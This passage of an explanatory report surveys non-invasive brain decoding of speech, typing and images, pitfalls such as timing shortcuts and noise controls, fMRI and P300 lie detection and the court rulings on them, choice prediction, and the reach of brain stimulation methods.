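Different wordings of the same idea lead to similar predictions, so the decoder recovers meaning better than exact words. When one volunteer heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". Word error rates were 92–94%, only slightly below the 96% for text the language model produced without brain data. On a measure of meaning, though, the output beat chance at 72–82% of the points in the story. When volunteers silently told themselves one-minute stories they had rehearsed, the output also resembled the right story more than chance would predict.

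The volunteers could also resist the decoder. While a story played, they silently counted in sevens, named and pictured animals, or told themselves a different story. Naming animals and telling another story both made the output significantly less accurate. Resisting this way takes constant effort, and the researchers warned that future decoders might overcome it. An unwilling person could more simply move their head or refuse to spend 16 hours training the decoder.

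That training was essential in 2023, because decoders fitted to other people's brains did barely better than chance. Two years later, Tang and Huth reduced it to about an hour. A new participant listens to the same stories or watches the same short silent films as the original volunteers. Software then maps the newcomer's brain activity onto the volunteers' so that the existing decoder can interpret it. The output is less accurate than with full training but can still convey the gist. This makes covert training a little easier to imagine, because someone who would never agree to train a decoder might watch a film in a scanner for another reason.

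In *Cross-Subject Generalization in Decoding Perceived Speech from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with EEG and MEG. They trained a model on many listeners, adjusted it with recordings from a new listener, and tested whether it could identify which of 128 or 1,024 speech clips that person was hearing. The right clip was among the model's top ten choices more often than with earlier methods. But choosing from a list is much easier than producing text, and the new listener still had to supply training data.

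### Typed sentences from MEG

Typing is easier to decode than listening because it gives researchers an exact record of what a person was doing at each moment. For *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity* (Levy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a team from Meta and several research institutes recorded the brain activity of 35 healthy volunteers as they typed sentences they had briefly memorised. Their decoder, Brain2Qwerty, got 29% of characters wrong on average with MEG and 65% with EEG. MEG error rates ranged from 18% for the best participant to 47% for the worst.

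The volunteers in the preprint, *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), were all skilled typists. They read a Spanish sentence one word at a time, waited a second and a half, and typed it without seeing what they typed. A neural network used the half second of brain data around each key press to estimate which key it was. A second network refined these estimates using the rest of the sentence, and a language model trained on common letter sequences from Spanish Wikipedia corrected the result. The team tested the decoder on sentences that were not in its training data, and made sure that similar sentences were not split between the training and test sets.

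Even a 29% character error rate leaves many sentences unreadable. If errors were independent, a five-letter word would be entirely correct only 0.71⁵ ≈ 18% of the time. The true share is probably higher, because the language model tends to fix whole words.

Much of the signal comes from the typing movements. When Brain2Qwerty chose the wrong key, it was usually close to the correct one, and the network's internal representations split cleanly into left-hand and right-hand keys. Before it used the rest of the sentence, it also got more characters wrong where people had mistyped (71%) than where they had hit the correct key (52%).

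Even so, some of the output looks like a reading of the person's intentions, though this is probably due largely to the language model. One volunteer typed "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS", and Brain2Qwerty produced the intended sentence, "el beneficio supera los riesgos" (the benefit outweighs the risks). In another recording of the same sentence, the output before the language model corrected it was "el geneficon cupera los riesgoo".

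The second version needs no record of when the keys were pressed. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), nine people each spent ten hours in MEG, typing 22,000 sentences in total. The average word error rate was 39%, and half of the best participant's sentences were decoded with at most one wrong word. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. If that trend continues, going from 10 to 100 hours per person would help about as much as going from 1 to 10.

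Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) reports 61% word accuracy for the new version, compared with 8% for other non-invasive methods. But decoders do much better with typing than with listening. For heard speech, *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) puts the lowest previous word error rate for whole sentences at 88%. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026) notes that people who can't move their fingers have no clear way to use a decoder that relies on typing.

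Meta says the new version can decode in real time, but The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) reports that it can't. Either way, the user has to sit in a room-sized scanner, and watching the keyboard would show what they were typing far more accurately.

### Pictures and captions

Most image decoders depend on brain recordings of people looking at thousands of photographs. The best-known collection, the Natural Scenes Dataset, has fMRI scans from eight volunteers who each saw up to 10,000 photos over 30 to 40 sessions. A model learns to convert each pattern of brain activity into two lists of numbers, one describing the photo's rough layout and colours and the other its content. An image generator, like those that make pictures from written prompts, then produces a picture that fits both lists.

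Training has become much shorter here too. In 2024, Paul Scotti and colleagues trained a model called MindEye2 on seven of the volunteers, then needed only an hour of scans from the eighth to produce recognisable pictures.

The generator always produces a complete picture, however little the scan reveals. If the brain data indicate only "a train in a station", the generator still adds windows, a platform and a sky. One check is to run it several times on the same scan. If the number of windows changes between runs, the scan did not determine it. A detail that stays the same could still come from the generator, which has learned what trains usually look like.

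Accuracy scores can hide this problem. A common test is whether the reconstruction resembles the true photo more than it resembles another photo from the test set. Suppose there are 100 test photos, ten each of trains, beaches, cats and seven other kinds, and a decoder can recognise the kind of photo but nothing else. For each photo, it will win the comparison with all 90 photos of other kinds and, by luck, with half of the nine others of the same kind:

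(90 + 4.5) / 99 ≈ 95%

A decoder that can distinguish only ten labels could therefore achieve such a high score. Ken Shirakawa, Yukiyasu Kamitani and colleagues found in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2025) that the test photos in the Natural Scenes Dataset closely resemble the training photos. Recent methods did much worse on a different dataset, whose test images came from categories absent from the training data.

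The newest announcements mostly concern speed. gen-ai.news' *Fastest-Ever 'Mind Reading' AI Model Can Reconstruct Images From Your Brain* (2026) describes an October 2026 system that reconstructs images faster than earlier ones, but gives no figures for speed or accuracy. Faster reconstruction would help with real-time use, but it doesn't show that more of the detail in the images comes from the brain.

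Other researchers produce sentences instead of pictures. Scientific American's *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity* describes "mind captioning", which generates descriptions of what a person is seeing or picturing. Tomoyasu Horikawa, who developed it, scanned six people while they watched more than 2,000 short videos. His software starts with meaningless text and keeps replacing words until the meaning fits the brain activity. The descriptions matched the right video out of 100 about half the time, against 1% by chance. When people recalled a video instead of watching it, the rate reached about 40% for the best participants. A caption can also contain invented detail, but a reader can check each claim against the video.

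### Inner speech from outside the skull

Decoding inner speech without surgery has gone much worse. Csaky (2023), in *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches*, recorded a few people many times with EEG and MEG and described the decoding results as "mostly negative". *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain, 2026) summarises the study that Csaky and colleagues published from this work in 2025. Participants silently read five words, repeated them in their heads on cue, or freely chose one to say in their heads and reported it afterwards. Decoders identified 30–40% of the words people read, compared with 20% by chance, but accuracy stayed at about chance for both kinds of inner speech. The signal during reading came mainly from the visual cortex, so the decoders may have recognised the look of each word instead of its meaning.

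Csaky's results show that a system may fail with inner speech even when it only has to choose between five words. They are compatible with Tang and colleagues' result for imagined stories, because Tang's team used fMRI, which locates brain activity better, and had a whole minute of a rehearsed story to match, whereas Csaky's decoders had to identify single words.

Some earlier studies reported decoding imagined phrases from MEG with high accuracy, but their participants imagined each phrase immediately after seeing or hearing it. Marquardt and colleagues point out that the decoders may have picked up lingering activity from the real phrase.

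Lack of training data is a major obstacle to decoding spontaneous inner speech. To train a decoder, researchers would need recordings labelled with what the person was thinking at each moment, but they would need a working decoder to get those labels. A man may truthfully report that he just thought "I like bananas", but he can't say whether it was 400 or 1,500 milliseconds ago, and an EEG signal can change completely between those two moments. Researchers also have no way to check whether he was daydreaming.

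Marquardt and colleagues therefore used silent reading as a substitute for inner speech. One person read about 240,000 words over 49 hours while wearing 19 EEG electrodes, and the team varied the font, size and colour to make the appearance of each word less useful to the decoder. Decoding was reliably better than chance and improved with more data. Removing the electrodes at the back of the head, which are closest to the visual areas, cut the gain for individual words by about a third. It is not yet known whether a decoder trained on reading will work on inner speech.

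### When noise scores as well as a brain

Many decoders of heard speech follow the design in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025). Researchers already know when each word began, and they cut out the three seconds of EEG or MEG that follow. A neural network then processes all the segments from a sentence together and guesses each word.

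Each segment of the recording lasts three seconds, much longer than most words, so neighbouring segments overlap. Suppose one word starts at 10.0 seconds and the next at 10.2. A bump in the recording at 11.0 seconds will appear 1.0 seconds into the first segment and 0.8 seconds into the second. The difference of 0.2 seconds is roughly how long the first word lasted. Even if the bump has nothing to do with the brain, that length helps identify the word, because "the" is usually much shorter than "hospital".

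Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, tested how much word timing helps a decoder, using 50 common words, where guessing would be right 2% of the time. The decoder identified 22.3% of words from MEG, 22.0% from an artificial signal, and 22.9% from only the time between words. When the researchers removed the timing clue by decoding each MEG segment separately, the score was 9.5%. The recordings therefore contained some information about the words, but in the original design it added almost nothing to what the decoder got from timing.

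The original results contain another sign of the problem. Processing the words together helped in all but two of the nine datasets, and those two came from people who read words on a screen at a fixed pace, so the timing carried no information. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HDND*, built on the design and reported better scores in all nine of their comparisons, but the scores for natural speech could also depend on timing.

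In *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation* (November 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues found the same flaw using a more lenient score, the share of cases with the right word among the decoder's top ten choices. With 50 words to choose from, guessing would give 20%. Brain recordings scored 63.7% and random noise 63.2%. Word length alone averaged 60.9% across two decoders, while a constant input gave 21.6%.

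The team found two other hints. If the network receives one sentence at a time, it can infer how many words the sentence has, and a one-word sentence is often "yes" or "okay". The network may also learn how long the recording lasts. This helps a great deal when the test and training participants hear the same sentences, because the length can identify the sentence. In one such test, the network got 24.4% of speech sounds wrong when given noise, compared with 36.2% when given real brain recordings.

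In everyday use, a decoder would have to detect when each word starts. The detectors the team trained found only 61% of word onsets and produced many false ones. When the researchers removed all three hints, brain recordings had a small but measurable advantage over noise in only one of three datasets, LibriBrain, which has more than 50 hours of MEG from one person. For whole sentences, brain recordings did not consistently beat noise in any test.

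### Checking a decoding result

The most useful check is a noise control, in which researchers both train and test the decoder on noise instead of brain data and leave everything else the same. A decoder trained on real recordings may do badly on noise simply because noise differs from its training data, so testing a finished decoder on noise isn't enough. If the system includes a language model, readers should also look for the language model's score on its own.

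Jayalath and Parker Jones reported that score for their corrected decoder, SimpleB2T. They combined MEG recordings of one person hearing individual words in audiobooks and other speech to form short messages that a patient might want to send. The language model alone got 73.8% of words wrong. One brain recording per word reduced this to 65.6%, and five reduced it to 36.6%. With brain data from the wrong words, the error rate was 88.3%, so the right recordings clearly helped. But they gave the decoder the number of words in each message and a vocabulary of only 92 words. They also told the language model that a patient was speaking to hospital staff. With a general prompt instead, the error rate was 55.2%.

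A decoder also has to work on sentences that were not in its training data, since otherwise it may only be recognising sentences from that data. Testing on new people is a separate check, and passing it proves little if the decoder can still use timing cues. Jayalath and Parker Jones's noise-based decoder worked about as well on recordings from 32 other listeners, because a word's duration doesn't depend on who is listening.

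*Technical Report on RUNE* (Yang and Duan, 2026) reports that the right word was among the top ten of 50 in 64.1% of cases, up from 47.2% for the previous system. The report acknowledges that RUNE receives the start time of every word and uses overlapping segments of the recording. About 96% of its training examples came from the one person it was tested on. The report includes no noise control, so RUNE's score doesn't show how much the brain data contributed. Zhang, Li and colleagues got 63.2% with noise, but in different tests, so their result doesn't show that RUNE ignores the brain data. In a version without the final language model, the right word came first only about 12% of the time.

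Brain2Qwerty does much better. When Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the MEG data for its first version with artificial signals, accuracy fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, close to the chance level of 3.45%. The 34.9% is lower than the 71% accuracy implied by the published error rate partly because it counts rare letters as heavily as common ones.

| Decoder | Does brain data help? | New sentences | New people | Timing |
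|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI story decoder (2023) | Yes for meaning, barely for exact words | Passes | Barely above chance without extra training | Estimates the pace of speech from the scan |
| Brain2Qwerty, first version | Yes | Passes | Untested | Needs the time of each key press, but this explains little of the score |
| Word decoder of 2025 | Almost no gain over noise in natural speech | Passes | Works, but so does noise | Needs word onsets, and overlaps reveal word length |
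| SimpleB2T | Yes | Passes | Untested | Needs word onsets, but has no overlaps |
| RUNE | Untested | Mostly passes | Untested | Needs word onsets, and overlaps reveal word length |

The second version of Brain2Qwerty doesn't need the time of each key press, so overlapping excerpts of the recording can't reveal the answer. A control test with noise in place of brain data would still be worthwhile, because the length of a recording might hint at the answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested only EEG and MEG, and they note that fMRI decoders could have different shortcuts. For image decoders, the most informative test would use a kind of picture that was absent from the brain training data and that the generator doesn't usually draw.

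## Testing for lies and hidden knowledge

For a detective who suspects a man of murder, it would be enough to know whether the man's denial is a lie, or whether he recognises a detail that only the killer could know. Each question has two possible answers, so a test can work with a much cruder signal than a speech decoder needs. Researchers mostly use fMRI to look for lies and EEG to look for recognition.

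### Comparing lies with truths in a scanner

According to *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection*, the fMRI method assumes that the truth comes to mind first and that a liar has to hold it back. If holding it back takes extra effort, the blood signal should differ between lies and truths.

In a typical experiment, volunteers "steal" either a ring or a watch and then deny taking each one. One denial is true and the other false, so each person's lie can be compared with their own true answer. In 2005, Andrew Kozel and colleagues fitted a model to data from 30 people and tested it on 31 others. It correctly identified the stolen object for 28 of the 31 (90%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

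Later results were worse. *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (Stranch, 2012), a federal appeal ruling, summarises testimony from Steven Laken, whose company Cephos sold fMRI lie tests. Laken reported accuracies of 86–97% in laboratory studies, but only 71% in a 2009 study that included a mock act of sabotage. He also said the method had "a huge false positive problem", because it classified truthful people as liars about 60–70% of the time. In one study, it correctly identified only 6% of truthful people.

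One reason may be that lying has no single pattern of brain activity. *Historical Techniques of Lie Detection* describes a study in which lying about a theft mainly activated the prefrontal cortex, and another in which lying about firing a gun activated partly different areas. A third study found no area whose activity reliably indicated lies in individuals, and the best one worked in 71% of participants. These areas also respond to other kinds of mental effort, so inferring a lie from their activity is reverse inference.

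People can also beat the test. In 2011, Giorgio Ganis and colleagues scanned volunteers as they looked at several dates and hid the fact that one mattered to them. At first, the scans identified every volunteer. Then the volunteers learned to make a tiny finger or toe movement when they saw certain unimportant dates, which made those dates matter too, and accuracy fell to 33%. The review *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* suggests that doing mental arithmetic during the control questions would have a similar effect, and notes that a well-rehearsed lie may take too little effort to detect.

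The biggest uncertainty is how the results apply to real suspects. *Integrating Brain Science and Law* notes that the studies that reported accuracy of 90% or more used willing and fairly relaxed people. Most lied because a researcher told them to, and they had little to lose if the scan detected the lie. A real defendant may be truthful but terrified of prison, or guilty and practiced at telling the same story for years. Researchers can't easily measure accuracy in such cases, because often only the suspect knows the truth.

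### Looking for signs of recognition

The concealed information test checks whether a person recognises details of a crime, not whether he is lying. It presents one real detail among several false ones that would seem just as plausible to an innocent person, according to *Looking to Deceive* (2026). For example, a suspect might see the names of five poisons, one of which killed the victim. If he consistently responds more strongly to that one, he probably recognises it as the poison used.

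The EEG version measures the P300, a positive voltage that peaks about 300 milliseconds or more after a person notices something rare and meaningful. A single P300 is hard to see among the brain's other activity, so the examiner shows each item many times and averages the responses.

Asking about several details protects innocent people. If a suspect knows nothing about the crime, the real item has a one in five chance of producing the strongest response. The chance of this happening on four separate questions is

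(1/5)⁴ = 1/625

The test works only if the details stay secret. An innocent suspect who has read about the poison in a newspaper or heard about it from a detective will also recognise it, as will a witness. The test can also miss a guilty person who never noticed the detail or has forgotten it.

P300 tests have had better laboratory results than fMRI lie detection. Ewout Meijer and colleagues pooled the published P300 studies in 2014 and found that the average scores of people with and without the hidden knowledge differed by about 1.9 standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, a cut-off halfway between the averages would classify about 83% of each group correctly. *Neurophysiological Approaches to Lie Detection* (2025) describes a face-recognition test that had a similar median accuracy, 81.9%, but involved only ten people.

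In a 2011 experiment by John Meixner and Peter Rosenfeld, students planned a mock terrorist attack. The P300 test identified all 12 planners and wrongly flagged none of the 12 people who had planned something harmless. But 12 people are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a test that wrongly flagged 22% of innocent people would still clear all 12 about one time in 20. The planners had also just studied the details, whereas a real suspect may be tested months after the crime.

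Early P300 tests were easy to beat. In 2004, Rosenfeld and colleagues taught volunteers to respond secretly to some of the irrelevant items, for example by wiggling a toe, so that those items also produced a P300. One version of the test caught 82% of guilty volunteers without this trick and 18% with it. In another version, the trick reduced the share caught from 92% to 50%. Slow reaction times at first revealed who was using the trick, but a week later their reaction times looked normal and the test caught only 58% of them.

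Rosenfeld's group then developed the Complex Trial Protocol. In the older test, people had to look out for a separate target while the crime detail appeared, and the two tasks competed for attention. The new test separates the tasks, so the crime detail produces a larger P300. *The effect of mental countermeasures* cites several studies in which the protocol resisted countermeasures. Another approach is to show items so quickly that people notice only the familiar ones. *Breakthrough percepts of familiar faces* (2026) explains that people can't give an irrelevant item a secret meaning if they don't notice it repeating. These tests are probably harder to beat, but the evidence comes from volunteers, not from criminals who have had months to practise.

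### Why most people a good test flags may be innocent

Suppose an agency tests 1,000 employees, ten of whom are lying about leaking documents. The test correctly identifies 90% of liars (its sensitivity) and 90% of truthful people (its specificity).

liars flagged = 10 × 0.9 = 9

truthful people flagged = 990 × 0.1 = 99

share of flagged people who are lying = 9 / (9 + 99) ≈ 8%

The test is right 90% of the time, but more than nine in ten of the people it flags are telling the truth. If half the employees were lying, 90% of those flagged would be liars. The accuracy claimed for a test therefore means little without an estimate of what share of the people tested are lying.

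The result would be much worse with the false positive rates Laken described. A test that caught all ten liars but flagged 65% of truthful people would flag about 650 employees, of whom 1.5% would be lying.

Such a test could still help clear suspects. Stanford Law School's *Neuroimaging Evidence in Criminal Cases* (2026) notes that the 2009 study suggested fMRI might rule out an innocent suspect but would be of little use in identifying a guilty one. Clearing suspects this way depends on liars almost never passing the test, which nobody has shown for people trying to beat the scan.

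A second test will probably repeat some of the first test's errors, since someone who fails because the questions frighten her will probably be frightened again. If errors on the two tests were independent, retesting the 108 flagged employees would leave about eight liars and ten truthful people. With repeated errors, more truthful people would probably remain flagged.

### Courts in the United States

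American judges have repeatedly rejected fMRI lie tests. In 2010 a Brooklyn judge excluded one because deciding whether to believe a witness is the jury's job, according to Discover's *Neuroscience Goes to Court*.

The leading case involved Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies treated nursing home patients and who was accused of overcharging public health insurance. Laken scanned him twice in December 2009. Semrau passed the scan about billing codes and failed the other, about charges for a different service. Laken blamed the failure on fatigue and scanned him again two weeks later, and Semrau passed.

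The trial court excluded the results, and the appeal court agreed in 2012. Stranch noted that the method had no known error rate outside the laboratory. Semrau was 63, while the volunteers in Laken's studies were 50 or younger. The prosecution had not known about the scans, so Semrau risked nothing by taking them. The result covered all his answers together, so he could have lied in answer to some of the most important questions and still passed.

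The court also worried about the third scan, because an examiner who can dismiss every failure could keep testing until the suspect passes. If a liar has a 10% chance of passing each scan, and the scans are independent, he has a 27% chance of passing at least one of three.

Courts have considered P300 tests less often. In 2001 an Iowa judge considered a "brain fingerprinting" test that supported Terry Harrington's claim that he was innocent of a 1977 murder, but refused him a new trial. Iowa's Supreme Court ordered a new trial in 2003 because the prosecution had withheld police reports, not because of the brain test.

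No American court appears to have relied on an fMRI lie test to decide whether someone was truthful. Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor, says in *Can A Brain Scan Tell If You're Lying?* that even a method better than the polygraph would not be good enough for important decisions. Moriarty (2026), also a law professor, urges judges to ask whether anyone has tested such evidence in the real world. Judges accept brain evidence on other questions, such as the extent of an injury, according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025).

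### Courts in India

India went much further at first. In June 2008 a court sentenced Aditi Sharma to life in prison for poisoning her former fiancé, and a brain test played a major part in the conviction. Sharma agreed to wear electrodes while listening to statements about the crime, mixed with neutral ones such as "the sky is blue", according to the Carnegie Council (2010). The test's developers said her brain activity proved that she had taken part in the events and not just heard about them. The Bombay High Court later released her on bail because the evidence was insufficient, but its decision didn't mention the brain test.

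In *Smt. Selvi & Ors. v. State of Karnataka* (2010), the Supreme Court of India then banned forced use of P300 tests, polygraphs and "truth serum", a sedative that makes people talk more freely, ruling that it violates the right against self-incrimination. Courts can't use the results of even a voluntary test as evidence, because the person doesn't consciously control the responses. But they can admit something the police find through a voluntary test, such as a hidden weapon.

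Indian police and litigants still ask for these tests. In 2025 the Supreme Court overturned an order that had accepted a police plan to give truth serum to every suspect in the case of a missing woman. The court added that a suspect can ask for such a test but has no absolute right to it, and that a conviction can't rest on the result alone (Karol, *Amlesh Kumar versus The State of Bihar*, 2025). In August 2026 a Delhi court refused a request for polygraph and brain tests from three men accused of leaking a medical entrance exam (Business Standard, *Neet-UG 2026 paper leak*, 2026). A month later the Delhi High Court ruled that a murdered woman's father could not force the suspects to take truth serum (Thapliyal, *Complainant Can't Force Unwilling Accused To Undergo Narco Test*, 2026).

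The judges in the 2010 case also worried that the threat of a test could frighten people into confessing, especially people who don't know their rights and can't afford a lawyer. This could happen even if the test doesn't work, as long as the suspect believes it does.

### Predicting a choice before the person makes it

A related claim is that a scan can reveal a decision several seconds before the person is aware of it. This comes mainly from *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008). Fourteen volunteers lay in an fMRI scanner and watched letters that changed every half second. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They pressed after about 22 seconds on average, and usually said they had decided in the second before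 pressing.

The researchers trained decoders to predict which button each person would press. Activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, carried some information about the choice seven seconds before the decision. Because the blood response is slow, the team estimated that the neural activity came up to ten seconds before the decision. But these early predictions were right at most about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

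Habit can make choices equally predictable without any brain data. For example, if someone switches sides on 60% of presses, always guessing a switch will be right 60% of the time. Soon and colleagues checked that signals from one trial didn't carry over into the next. But Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska reported in 2012 that people's choices in this kind of task are not random, and that a program given only their earlier choices predicted the next one about as well as the brain data had.

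Even if the early signal is real, it may reflect a slight leaning rather than a decision. A woman who usually orders coffee is likely to order it tomorrow, even though she hasn't decided yet. In a press release published by idw, a German science news service, the researchers said they didn't know where the brain makes the final decision or whether a person can still reverse it.

In the same group's 2013 follow-up, people chose whether to add or subtract numbers. The decoder again predicted their choice correctly about 60% of the time, four seconds ahead, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Yet another experiment showing that conscious “decisions” are made unconsciously* (2013). Predictions are much more accurate just before a movement. In 2011, Itzhak Fried and colleagues used electrodes in epilepsy patients to record 256 neurons in an area that prepares movements, and could predict with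 over 80% accuracy that a patient was about to decide to move, but only 0.7 seconds ahead.

People can also change their minds after the brain begins preparing a movement. In a 2016 experiment by Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues, a computer monitored volunteers' EEG and showed a stop signal when it found signs that they were about to press a pedal. The volunteers could cancel the movement until about 0.2 seconds before it began.

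## Stimulating the brain: what each method reaches

Someone who could read a person's brain perfectly would still need a way to change its activity to control them. Methods for doing this differ widely in how deep they reach, how many neurons they affect and how far researchers have got in using them on people.

### Electrodes in the brain

Current from an electrode can push the membrane voltage of nearby neurons past the threshold for a spike. *And Then There Was Light* explains that the membrane takes time to charge, so a short pulse must be stronger than a long one to have the same effect. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon places a thin lead with several metal contacts deep in the brain and connects it to a battery-powered pulse generator, usually under the skin of the chest. The generator typically sends more than a hundred pulses a second. Doctors mostly use DBS for Parkinson's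 disease and other movement disorders.

Suppose each pulse affects all the tissue within 3 millimetres of a contact. At the density of human temporal cortex, about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre, this gives

volume = 4/3 × π × 3³ ≈ 113 cubic millimetres

neurons = 113 × 25,700 ≈ 2.9 million

The second figure is only a rough guide, because neuron density in deep targets may be quite different. The volume used is also rather large. *Analysis of patient-specific stimulation with segmented leads in the subthalamic nucleus* modelled the tissue that DBS activates at the currents that help patients. The median volume was 8.2 cubic millimetres when current flowed in all directions and 4.5 when doctors steered it to one side. At the same density, those volumes would contain about 210,000 and 120,000 neurons.

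Counting the neurons in the activated volume still underestimates the effect, because axons from elsewhere pass through it. Many axons have an insulating coat with small gaps, called nodes, where the membrane is exposed. *Effects of Synchronous Electrode Pulses on Neural Recruitment During Multichannel Microstimulation* describes a model in which a neuron fires if even one of its nodes lies in the activated volume. Its cell body may be several centimetres away, and the spike travels from the node in both directions.

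These passing fibres can matter for treatment. *Distance to white matter trajectories is associated with treatment response* links the success of DBS for depression to how close the electrodes are to certain bundles of axons. *Computational Modeling and Neuroimaging Techniques for Targeting during Deep Brain Stimulation* summarises a 2006 model of monkeys with Parkinson's symptoms, in which the current activated fibres from two structures, but only activation of the fibres from one was associated with relief.

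The neurons don't all respond in the same way either. In *Human single-neuron activity is modulated by intracranial theta burst stimulation*, researchers sent short bursts of current into the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, while epilepsy patients did a memory task. They recorded single neurons there and in three other areas. About 30% of the neurons changed their firing rate, some firing more and others less, after different delays and for different lengths of time. Choosing where to put the electrode would therefore not be enough to make one group of cells fire more and its neighbours fire less.

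### Magnetic pulses

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) makes neurons fire without surgery. An operator holds a coil against the head and sends a strong current through the coil for about 400 millionths of a second. The current creates a rapidly changing magnetic field, which passes through the skull and induces an electric field in the brain underneath. According to *Cellular Mechanisms of Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation in Climbing Fibers and Purkinje Neurons*, US regulators have approved TMS for migraine and for depression that other treatments have not relieved, but scientists still disagree about which part of a neuron the pulse activates first.

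A strong enough TMS pulse over the motor cortex makes a hand muscle twitch. Numssen, Kuhnke and colleagues (2024), in *Electric-field-based dosing for TMS*, found the weakest pulse that did this half the time in each of 18 volunteers, then calculated the field it produced in the cortex. The field averaged 59.5 volts per metre and was between 50 and 70 in 15 of the 18 people. Other researchers put the threshold higher; *Investigating the cortical regions involved in MEP modulation in tDCS*, for example, uses 100 volts per metre.

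The field weakens with depth, so TMS activates axons near the surface of the brain much more easily than deep structures (*Navigated Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation (nTMS)*). The field also spreads sideways, and *Neural effects of transcranial magnetic stimulation at the single-cell level* estimated from a model of pulses in monkeys that its effective width was about 20 millimetres. The area where neurons fire in direct response may be much smaller. The review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* describes monkey recordings in which neurons two millimetres or more from the centre showed no significant burst of spikes, though their firing rates began to rise and fall in a slow rhythm. A pulse can therefore disturb a wide area even if it makes few of the neurons there fire immediately.

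### Weak currents through the scalp

Some devices pass a steady or alternating current of one or two milliamps (thousandths of an ampere) between electrodes on the scalp. Much of the current flows through the skin instead of the brain, so for years researchers could only estimate the strength of the electric field inside the brain.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Measurements and models of electric fields in the in vivo human brain*, measured it in ten epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their heads, 1,380 in total. They used the measurements to correct computer models of each patient's head. At 2 milliamps, the usual maximum, the strongest field anywhere in the cortex was about 0.8 volts per metre. The threshold in Numssen and colleagues' TMS study was

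59.5 / 0.8 ≈ 74

times as high. This comparison is slightly unfair to scalp currents, because a TMS pulse is very short and a slower field doesn't have to be as strong. DBS pulses are shorter still, often 60 millionths of a second, and *Cognitive effects of STN-DBS on mental rotation performance in Parkinson’s disease* counts tissue as activated only above 190 volts per metre. But slow fields also have a threshold. *Neurophysiological mechanisms of transcranial alternating current stimulation* reviews animal experiments and puts the field needed to drive groups of neurons to fire at more than 4 volts per metre, which is still five times what scalp currents produce.

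Weaker fields can still affect neurons that are already active. In the same review, fields of 0.2 to 0.5 volts per metre were enough to shift the timing of spikes to follow the current's rhythm. *Network remodeling induced by transcranial brain stimulation* describes a model neuron with constant background input. Shifting its membrane voltage by only a tenth of a millivolt changed its firing rate by more than 10%, although a much larger shift could not make a resting neuron fire. Scalp currents therefore mainly change, by a small amount, how easily neurons respond, rather than making them fire.

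They are also hard to aim. When Huang and colleagues placed electrodes over the forehead and the back of the head, the peak field halfway to the centre of the brain was about three-quarters of the peak at the surface.

The field rises in proportion to the current, by roughly 0.4 volts per metre for each milliamp. Reaching the TMS threshold would therefore take about 150 milliamps, and pain in the skin sets in long before that. *5 kHz Transcranial Alternating Current Stimulation* tested a very fast alternating current, chosen partly to avoid the pain. It estimated that 5 milliamps produced a peak field of only 1.35 volts per metre, and the stimulation did not change how readily the motor cortex responded.

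### Interfering electric fields

Temporal interference is an attempt to get scalp currents to affect deep areas while sparing the cortex above them. It uses two pairs of electrodes with slightly different frequencies, such as 2,000 and 2,010 cycles per second. Where the two fields are equally strong and point the same way, they add up to

cos(2π × 2000*t*) + cos(2π × 2010*t*) = 2 cos(2π × 5*t*) × cos(2π × 2005*t*)

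The two currents combine into a fast oscillation whose strength rises and falls ten times a second, like the beating sound of two guitar strings slightly out of tune. Neurons mostly can't follow 2,000 cycles per second because their membranes charge too slowly, but they may respond to the slower rise and fall. Researchers can move the place where this rise and fall is strongest by changing the balance between the two currents (*Temporal Interference Electrical Stimulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*).

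Temporal interference still produces only a weak field deep in the brain. *Temporal interference stimulation targets deep brain regions by modulating neural oscillations* calculates that each milliamp makes the field in deep areas swing by up to 0.36 volts per metre, while the cortex gets a steadier field of up to 0.48 volts per metre. At 2 milliamps, the deep swing would be about 0.7 volts per metre, in the same range as the fields from ordinary scalp stimulation. In the model, a swing of 60 volts per metre required 167 milliamps.

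Some evidence suggests that temporal interference stimulation can reach its target. *Non-invasive temporal interference electrical stimulation of the human hippocampus* reports that, in a cadaver, the rise and fall in the electric field's strength was greatest in the hippocampus, with little in the cortex above it. In healthy volunteers, fMRI showed a change in hippocampal activity. At such low field strengths, the method is more likely to adjust the timing of active neurons than to make quiet ones fire.

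### Focused ultrasound

Ultrasound can reach deep areas much more precisely. Many small sources around the head send out sound waves timed to arrive at one point together. The waves push on the tissue there, which probably opens stretch-sensitive channels in neurons' membranes, according to *Transcranial Ultrasound Stimulation as an Emerging Treatment for Substance use Disorder*.

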